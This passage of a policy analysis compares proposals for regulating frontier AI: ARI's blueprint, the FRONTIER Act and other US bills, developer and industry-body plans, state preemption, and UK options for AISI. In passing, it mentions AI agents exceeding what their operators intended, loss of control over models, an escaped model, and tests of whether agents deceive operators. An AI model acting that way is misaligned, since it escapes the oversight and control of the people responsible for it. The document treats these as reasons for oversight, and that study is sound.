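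So far this resembles California's law with a longer list, but the regulator would also set minimum standards that every framework must meet. It would decide these standards itself, drawing on developers' published commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, independent research and the findings of its own examiners. ARI says the standards should take account of what has been proven feasible but not be limited to it. If one developer showed that its biological filters stop skilled attackers, the regulator could require comparable protection from all developers in the next cycle. It could also require more than any company had yet achieved.

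The blueprint also forbids the regulator to leave the public with a smaller safety margin in any cycle than in the one before. ARI proposes this because developers can currently revise their own commitments at will, as Anthropic did in February. The regulator may still relax a technical requirement if safety science has made it unnecessary, provided the safety margin stays the same.

This rule is attractive but hard to apply, because a safety margin has no agreed unit. Tests for biological risk go out of date within months, and when the regulator replaces one, somebody has to show that the new margin is at least as large as the old one. Developers and advocacy groups could both take that question to court. The rule might also lead a regulator to set weaker standards at first, since it would have trouble loosening one that turned out to be too strict.

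Private auditors might eventually check compliance, but only the government would ever judge adequacy. ARI regards adequacy as a question of policy, because the answer shapes the next set of standards. The compliance work could move in three phases, separately for each risk domain:

1. Government examiners do all of it.
2. The government and an accredited private verifier, chosen by the developer, each examine the developer.
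3. Two private verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one of them while the government assigns the other.

A domain would move to the next phase only after the regulator had certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough competent verifiers. Even in the last phase, the government would do some of the examinations itself so that it could reproduce the verifiers' work and notice when their results looked too lenient. ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before competence. It also accepts that a healthy market for verifiers may never develop, in which case the scheme would stay in the first phase.

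Several rules are meant to keep the verifiers honest. Developers would pay their fees into a fund that the regulator administers, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. Large differences between two examinations of the same developer would trigger a review.

ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that the standards have not anticipated. A senior official named in the statute could halt training, internal use or release, order specific mitigations, or recall a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would stay in force while the court decided, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

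A less conspicuous provision of ARI's plan, which may matter more, would halt further development or deployment while a mitigation's adequacy is in dispute. If a developer's biological tests gave unclear results and it relied on refusal training without filters, the European Commission could order filters only if it had a serious and substantiated concern, whereas ARI's plan would make the developer wait until the dispute was resolved. This comes close to licensing for any model whose safeguards the regulator doubts, and unlike the emergency orders, the halt has no stated time limit. A slow or hostile regulator could hold back a release by disputing a safeguard, so a bill based on the plan would need a deadline and a route to court for these cases too.

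ARI also worries that AI-driven research could advance faster than any process for updating standards. It therefore proposes that developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, using figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. They would report any material change within four business days.

The blueprint leaves the choice of regulator open. The Commerce Department could hold all the functions, or Congress could divide them among several bodies. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

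### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most developed bill, seems on first reading to give a public official much the same power. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" and would have to review them every year. The Great American AI Act draft had relied on CAISI to license auditors. Moving that job to a new official would spare CAISI from policing companies whose cooperation it needs for testing.

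How much the under secretary could demand is uncertain. The regulations must address at least nine topics, including the developer's risk thresholds and the security of its model weights. But the bill frames each topic as information about what the developer does, much as California does. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". It also says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that requires developers to have a framework and sets the fines for violations does not mention those requirements.

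An ambitious under secretary could still try to specify which biological test result makes filters mandatory. The phrase "minimum requirements" is broad enough to support that, and the list of topics is only a minimum. A developer would argue that Congress had asked only for disclosure. The sponsors could settle the matter by adding one sentence, and whether they do will show how much authority they intend to give the agency.

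The bill addresses adequacy more directly, but leaves the judgement to private firms. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the under secretary. The verifier judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, need only an annual compliance audit.

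Each applicant for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary grants the licence only after finding them adequate. Two licensed verifiers could therefore test the same biological safeguard differently, and the developer chooses which to hire. The definition of adequacy adds to the problem because it leaves a contractor paid by the developer to weigh benefits against public risk.

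The bill includes some checks on lenient verifiers. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The under secretary can also require extra assessments at any time. But the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct. ARI would accept limited protection while the government does the main examination, but would reduce that protection once the public depends on the private examination.

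If the verifier finds the biological safeguards inadequate and recommends filters, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The under secretary receives the verifier's original report and, later, this opinion. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but does not list rejecting the recommendation as a violation. It also directs the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, so it is weak support for ordering a developer to act.

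The next clear power in the July text is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk, so a model can be officially inadequate without being dangerous enough to stop. Trahan's revision of November 2026 addresses this gap with an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. For anyone who wants a public body to decide on safeguards, corrective orders would be the most important change, because they would let the government act on a finding of inadequacy before an emergency. Their value would depend on the standard an order has to meet, and an order based only on weighing benefits against risks would be easy to contest.

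The emergency power is stronger than ARI's. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination, then for renewable 90-day periods based on a full written finding. An order could allow a model to run only with specified safeguards, which amounts to a binding requirement for one developer. A company that broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison.

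A developer could get a quick hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review the preliminary order until a final order followed. Under ARI's plan, the government would have to go to court within three days. The longer period of 45 days gives officials time to investigate a model that has escaped, but it could also leave a mistaken or vindictive order in place for that long.

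In exchange, the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over informal pressure like that used this summer. These substantial benefits partly explain why a bill with criminal penalties might still appeal to the companies.

Developers would also have to report loss of control over a model within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have been covered. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to go further and add language on containing models. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, those models would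 fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

The sponsors argue that oversight should focus on the largest developers and give them clear rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the sponsors dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident to the under secretary, but the bill would not protect their jobs if they did.

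### Other proposals in Congress

Cantwell's framework would give the government more of the decision than the FRONTIER Act does. NIST would write "measurable" standards for catastrophic risks, including agents that escape from test environments, and companies could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This is in substance a licensing system, and it would give NIST a very different role, since companies now use its standards voluntarily.

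The framework has no bill text. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that penalties would be negotiated and could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide also suggested that government experts with national-security knowledge might test for help with biological weapons, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. This would match the tests to each group's expertise, but it leaves open who decides when two testers disagree about whether a model may be released.

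The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the bluntest penalty but specifies the least about safeguards. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. But as Biometric Update describes it, the bill requires developers to take part without setting a score that their models must reach. A developer with weak biological safeguards could take every test, receive a damning report and apparently still release the model.

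The senators want to start this way so that later rules rest on test results. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards and possibly licences. If the tests suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely, the department would also have to develop options that could include nationalisation. The department has classified facilities and some of the world's most powerful computers, which suit the biological and nuclear tests, but Thomas thinks it lacks a regulatory culture. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI is concerned that testing before release is not enough without a system for reporting what goes wrong afterwards.

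A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Lawmakers introduced it in July after the attack on Hugging Face. A shutdown power helps once a danger is visible, but it does not set requirements for the safeguards developers build beforehand.

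The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, announced on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors are Democrats Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It is an outline and not yet a bill. The FRONTIER Act shows that a missing cross-reference can be enough to keep a general promise of standards from becoming an enforceable duty.

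### What the developers propose

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepts that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules". The blueprint would require evaluation by CAISI before release, add annual independent audits and turn the common elements of the state laws into federal law. But as Khan explains, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer would have to explain why the remaining biological risk was "appropriately managed", but would not need the government's agreement.

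The case for this design is that a deadline protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, and that a public finding by CAISI would be embarrassing to ignore. Such a finding might also count against a developer in court, since OpenAI's proposal would not give companies blanket protection from liability for severe harms. But the public would be least protected when models arrive fastest, because CAISI would then be most likely to miss the deadline. Khan also notes that the plan depends on measurements that do not exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it evaluates.

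Anthropic's position has changed. Eight days after OpenAI, it proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

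The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It again called for strong public powers, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government authority to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. This wait is a safeguard requirement in the full sense, because it specifies what every developer must do and compliance can be checked from dates. Amodei opposes a general pause.

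David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion that expensive rules protect the companies that can afford them has some force, but less against schemes that cover only developers spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The contrast between Anthropic's October draft and its published plans suggests the opposite danger, that companies ask for strict rules in essays and milder ones in bill text. Legislators would do well to judge a developer's position by the statutory language it proposes.

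### An industry body under federal supervision

Google has proposed having a private body write the rules, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress uses similar arrangements for electricity reliability and horse racing. Under these arrangements, membership is compulsory, the industry funds the body, and a government agency can overrule it.

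Google published its version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said it should be running before the end of the year. Thomas, who had proposed the idea in April, also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator reporting to the SEC.

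The argument for such a body is mainly practical. It could write rules faster than a government department, draw on people who know how the models work, and pay engineers what they can earn elsewhere. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same advantages, but says it never has. That may be changing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government limits allow. Thomas also sees a political advantage, since the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will but could not remove a private body's board.

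Industry capture is the obvious objection, and Thomas tries to answer it through the design of the board. Governors with no business ties to the developers would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly, and no company would be guaranteed a seat. The body's enforcement staff would be separate from the staff who design its tests. Models would have to pass safety evaluations even for use inside the company that developed them.

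Thomas would also let the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Otherwise, he expects, the body would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The agency would have to approve every rule in any case, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate lawmaking to private parties.

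For biological filters, the supervisor might begin by asking for a minimum success rate against skilled attackers. The industry body would propose a figure, and the supervisor would accept, reject or replace it. To do that well, the supervisor would need its own evidence on what filters can achieve, so Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models. The industry body would save the government much of the drafting, but the government would still need its own experts who can recognise a weak rule. ARI's objection to letting developers write the rules applies here too. Under ARI's plan, even the private verifiers could not write or interpret the rules.

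An industry body could start without an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, who would be protected from antitrust liability, and make federal contracts conditional on following its standards. But a developer that did not need the contracts could stay out.

### What would happen to state law

Developers and many Republicans want one national rule to replace what Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, calls a patchwork of state laws. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the states' protections and put little in their place. The Great American AI Act draft provoked that fear because it would, for three years, displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call (2026) reported. One advocacy group called this "a generational mistake".

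The FRONTIER Act would displace state law on only three subjects, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This narrower scope won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the three subjects cover most of the content of the existing frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names all three laws as targets.

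New York's RAISE Act gives a state office the power to write rules, and other states might want to copy it. The office's clearest power, though, is to require more reporting and publication. The FRONTIER Act would forbid new duties of that kind, so New York could keep its office but have little left for it to regulate.

Oddly, the bill's wording seems to leave states more room to impose strict requirements than mild ones. A state law requiring developers to install biological filters would not concern disclosure, auditing or incident reports, so on a plain reading it would survive. A developer would probably argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole. The ban on "new" substantive obligations is also ambiguous, because a state could read it as sparing duties already in force. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, but a court would start with the bill's text.

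Timing is a more immediate problem. Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan, Congress might override state laws years before federal methods were ready. The July text of the FRONTIER Act poses a smaller version of the same risk. Its ban on state rules has no delayed start, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The first adequacy assessments would come later still, because the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. California could lose the power to enforce its law before anything replaced it. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

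ARI proposes that complying with a federal duty should satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still demand more. Developers would then face some variation between states, but there would still be a way to correct a weak federal standard.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has support from both parties, but in late August Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to consider and amend it in September. In mid-September, Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

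The Senate is further from agreement. In October its majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill without Cantwell, and the White House and some Republicans still favoured voluntary standards. Cruz has said he wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, which could mean the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers or something closer to Google's industry body. Private verification is therefore the most likely basis for a compromise, and the hardest part to negotiate will be whether a public official can overrule the verifier and order a safeguard.

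## The United Kingdom: a research institute, a regulator, or both

The British government is one of very few that can test frontier models before their release, but it has no legal power over the companies that build them. Unlike California, the UK does not even require developers to publish a safety framework.

*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes AISI's main job as testing new models before and after release so that any harmful capabilities can be addressed. AISI checks whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and looks for signs that people could lose control of the model.

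When the government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. AISI still holds to this. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. It added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", though the work could later inform formal technical standards.

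Part of the explanation is that Parliament has never given AISI any powers. AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and developers have more reason to be open with a research partner than with a body that could fine them.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) argued for regulating nearly all AI at the point of use, while AISI builds the evidence that informs government decisions. This works well enough for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, because a medical regulator already oversees hospitals, but it works badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a biological weapon at home, because no existing regulator oversees that use.

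### The law that never came

Before Labour won the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a statutory code would replace the voluntary arrangement and require companies to release their test data. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment, as Rough records. A new parliamentary session opened in 2026, but by October the government had still not introduced a bill.

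The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, but these powers mainly concern illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found that nobody had used them. The powers look like a poor basis for requiring biological filters or secure test environments.

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July, in evidence printed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had a statute that secured access to models before release. He said the UK was the only country besides the United States able to test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had won this access through the expertise it had built. He did not rule out legislation, but argued that anyone proposing it should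 therefore first show that it would not put the access at risk.

His argument shows that expertise can secure access to models, but not that a statute would end that access. It also became outdated less than four weeks later, when the European Commission gained enforceable powers to demand access to models, although these powers don't specifically cover testing before release.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, questioned how good the access was. He said AISI had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, but called the UK's ability to get access "very tenuous". AISI then lost access to models in September.

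Maynard also asked whether Britain could stop a release. Narayan conceded that it could not, but said it could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either, so it should concentrate on resilience. This is a good reason to strengthen hospitals and government networks against attack, but a weaker one for leaving closed models without any safeguard requirement, because their developers can still change or withdraw them.

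The government's tone changed more than its policy after the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was still considering the full range of interventions.

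At the Labour conference, however, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is much weaker than a prohibition. Copyright law also doesn't require a model's biological filters to work.

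In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on institutions. He recalled that early laws against child labour in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors. This history supports his claim that laws need capable people to enforce them. But unlike AISI, those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission and make rules for it.

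### The letter of 29 November and Burnham's response

AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed how uncertain they were. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they see "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems.

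The letter also described how far developers have automated their own research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures came from the companies, and the British government's main technical adviser, which used them to warn the prime minister about a central risk, had no legal power to check them.

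Press accounts of the letter describe warnings and findings, and mention no request for legal powers. This fits AISI's description of itself as a research organisation, but it should not settle whether AISI or another body needs such powers, because civil servants rarely use a published letter to ask for a law their minister has not proposed.

Burnham answered on 30 November by calling for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

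- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these aims is precise enough for a developer to know what to build. The third comes closest to a safeguard requirement, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In his statement, he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

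He did give AISI the unusual task of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. AISI does not want to mandate requirements, but governments might later make the text it drafts mandatory. If they do, whether AISI has advised or in effect regulated will depend on how much of its draft they change.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

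Twelve days before Burnham's statement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made the strongest parliamentary case for legislation. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and then representatives of four developers and of AISI.

It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first is that they don't define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. This leaves open what counts as adequate, and most of the other gaps are hard to close until that is settled.

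The UK government has no statutory right of access to models and no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers have no duty to prove safety before release or to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack sufficient protection. There are also gaps in the government's powers over how developers train, contain and internally use models, in its power to restrict or halt deployment, and in safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing model weights that cannot be recalled. Liability and redress for people who suffer harm are also weak.

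AISI could help with several of these through research alone, for example by developing better tests of whether filters withstand attack. But it could not close any of the three gaps in control without a law. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. For example, a developer that considered the remaining risk acceptable could still sell a model after AISI's testers had broken its biological filters.

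The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards it needs, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It wants AISI's research to inform those decisions, and says the country must protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that have made AISI's work possible. This is a reason to make the regulator separate from AISI, since giving AISI the power to punish developers could weaken both.

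The committee does not expect rules on developers to be enough, so it also proposes a statutory duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. A general duty to prevent harm would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for a new body in September. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants an oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain. This job would be much wider than setting safeguards for a few frontier developers, and a body that also had to deal with biased recruitment software might struggle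 to give frontier models enough attention.

Others oppose any new regulator. In a Lords debate in June, the Conservative peer Harper (2026) preferred that existing regulators apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. His approach avoids a new bureaucracy and suits most uses of AI, but it leaves the same gap as regulation at the point of use.

### Giving AISI the powers

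ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed in 2025 to turn AISI into the regulator. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make AISI an independent statutory body under its parent department, which the government has since abolished. ControlAI notes that ministers had already promised to give AISI a statutory role.

The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and would have to present a plan for reducing risks and shutting the model down. Data centres above a certain computing speed would need the second, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board would define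 the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Nobody could develop or deploy a model without a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. A company whose biological tests gave unclear results would have to wait, much as it would under ARI's plan.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities, including AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. On Anthropic's figures, that ban would now outlaw a method behind a quarter of the company's research. Some people would welcome this, given the warnings in AISI's letter. But it shows how quickly a ban meant as a precaution can come to prohibit existing work, and why a regulator would face strong pressure to interpret it narrowly.

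The main advantage of this design is that the people who test a model would also decide how to respond to the results. If they found a way around a biological filter, they could order a repair the next day without first persuading another agency. The UK would also not need to build a second team of specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

Giving AISI the power to fine developers would harm its relationship with them. At present a company can show AISI an embarrassing weakness and ask for help. If AISI could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to review each disclosure because it might become evidence. A statute can require a company to hand over a model and its test results, but it is much harder to make an engineer mention an attack that nobody has tried yet.

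This objection has limits. Narayan told MPs that AISI already shares what it learns with the national security agencies, and developers have continued to work with it. Voluntary candour also has little value if a company can withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient. Still, a body that loses its informal access may take years to replace it with formal powers, and meanwhile it would know less than AISI does now.

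The effect of enforcement powers on recruitment is harder to predict. AISI attracts researchers partly because they can study unreleased models and publish their work. Enforcement would bring investigations, hearings and appeals, along with stricter rules on moving between government and industry. Some researchers would leave, though others might join because the institute could act on their findings.

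The most serious problem is that AISI, as a regulator, would have to judge its own work. It helps developers improve their safeguards, so it could have to rule on whether a filter it helped design was adequate. It also runs powerful agents in its own experiments and reported one of the summer's incidents. If it wrote containment rules, someone else would need to check whether it followed them.

### Keeping the adviser separate

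For similar reasons, the FRONTIER Act would keep the licensing of auditors separate from CAISI. Britain already has such a split in telecoms security.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires telecoms companies to protect their networks. Ministers set specific measures in regulations and issue a detailed code of practice. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duties and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, supplies much of the technical advice behind the code but has no power to fine anyone. Ofcom can require a company that departs from the code to explain why, but departing from it does not automatically break the law.

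For frontier AI, this would mean that ministers decide how much biological risk the public should bear, a regulator turns that decision into requirements and enforces them, and AISI advises and tests. This division would fit the committee's view that elected politicians must answer for the level of risk. Developers would also have somebody to appeal to if they thought AISI's tests were wrong.

Separating the adviser from the regulator keeps companies candid only if the adviser does not pass on everything they tell it. In a 2023 agreement with the data-protection regulator, the NCSC promised never to share information that an organisation had given it in confidence without first seeking the organisation's consent. This encourages companies to ask for help after a cyberattack.

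The same promise would be too generous for frontier models if it covered everything. AISI might discover that a model gives usable help with a weapon, and the developer might refuse to let it tell the regulator. The law could let AISI keep research collaborations confidential, except in cases of serious and immediate danger, and let the regulator commission formal tests from AISI and receive the full results. Developers would also have to report serious findings to the regulator themselves, so that they could not use AISI's confidentiality to hide those findings.

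Separation would not entirely remove AISI's conflict of interest. If the regulator relied on AISI to test a filter that AISI had helped to improve, AISI would still be judging its own work, even though the regulator made the final decision. The regulator would need a second tester for such cases. It would also need enough specialists to notice when AISI's advice was weak or out of date. Some duplication is therefore unavoidable, but a few people able to challenge a test would cost far less than a second laboratory.

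The telecoms arrangement also suggests that this approach could be too slow for frontier AI. The first deadlines for the largest operators fell in March 2024, more than two years after the Act became law, even though the technology was fairly mature. Frontier developers would release several generations of models in that time. Ministers could shorten the process by starting with a few requirements, such as incident reporting and isolated test environments, and setting the harder thresholds later.

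On balance, the separate regulator looks like the better design, mainly because AISI's research and its help to developers are worth keeping and hard to combine with punishment. The case depends on the regulator having its own right to demand access to models. If it had to rely on the access AISI could get by agreement, a developer could weaken enforcement by cooperating less with the researchers.

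### How far a British requirement could reach

The committee observes that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. This limits both designs, though how much depends on which activity the law regulates.

Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies whose models AISI tests trains them in Britain, so a British rule on training, such as ControlAI's licence, would apply to little of the training it targets. Getty Images faced a similar problem in its copyright case against Stability AI. Breese reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

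A rule on supply would reach further, because Parliament could require any company that offers a frontier model to British users to adopt certain safeguards, wherever it trained the model. The EU AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act work this way, and the latter covers foreign websites with many British users. The regulator could fine a developer with British revenue or offices, or ask a court to restrict the service. A company with no British revenue or offices would be much harder to pursue.

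Such a rule would give Britain some control over the biological filters on products sold there. It would not stop someone abroad from using an unfiltered version to plan an attack on Britain, unless the developer found it easier to run the same filters everywhere. It would also do nothing about an experimental agent that escaped from a test in California, because nobody would have offered that agent to British users. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London, although an American company owns it. A British law could regulate how it contains agents in any experiments it runs there.

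Developers could respond to a demanding rule by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all. This would hurt British companies, and the UK has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller. A British law could reduce this risk by requiring the same safety framework and model report that signatories already send to the AI Office, and adding British tests only where AISI had found a specific weakness. Developers would then find it difficult to justify refusing on grounds of cost.

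Models with openly available weights are the hardest to regulate. Once people have copied the weights, a British regulator can act against companies that host or use the models in the UK but cannot restore a safeguard that someone has removed. Narayan is right that no country can deal with this alone, which is the best argument for Burnham's compact. But an international standard would still need national laws to enforce it, especially in the countries where developers are based, and the UK would be asking other governments to enact requirements that it has not yet imposed itself.

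## Writing a safeguard requirement that can be tested

The FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and the Commons committee's list of gaps all leave the wording of safeguard requirements to others, and that wording is hard to get right. For example, a rule that developers must have "adequate safeguards against biological misuse", like Article 55 of the EU AI Act, gives an inspector no test that a developer could fail.

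### Name the safeguard, fix the result or prescribe the process

The simplest kind of rule names the required safeguard. A regulator might, for example, require every developer to run classifiers like Anthropic's against biological misuse. An inspector can check this quickly, and developers know in advance what they have to build. Naming the safeguard also works where nobody can measure results well. For example, a regulator could require that agents under test have no live internet connection, and an inspector could check this without statistics.

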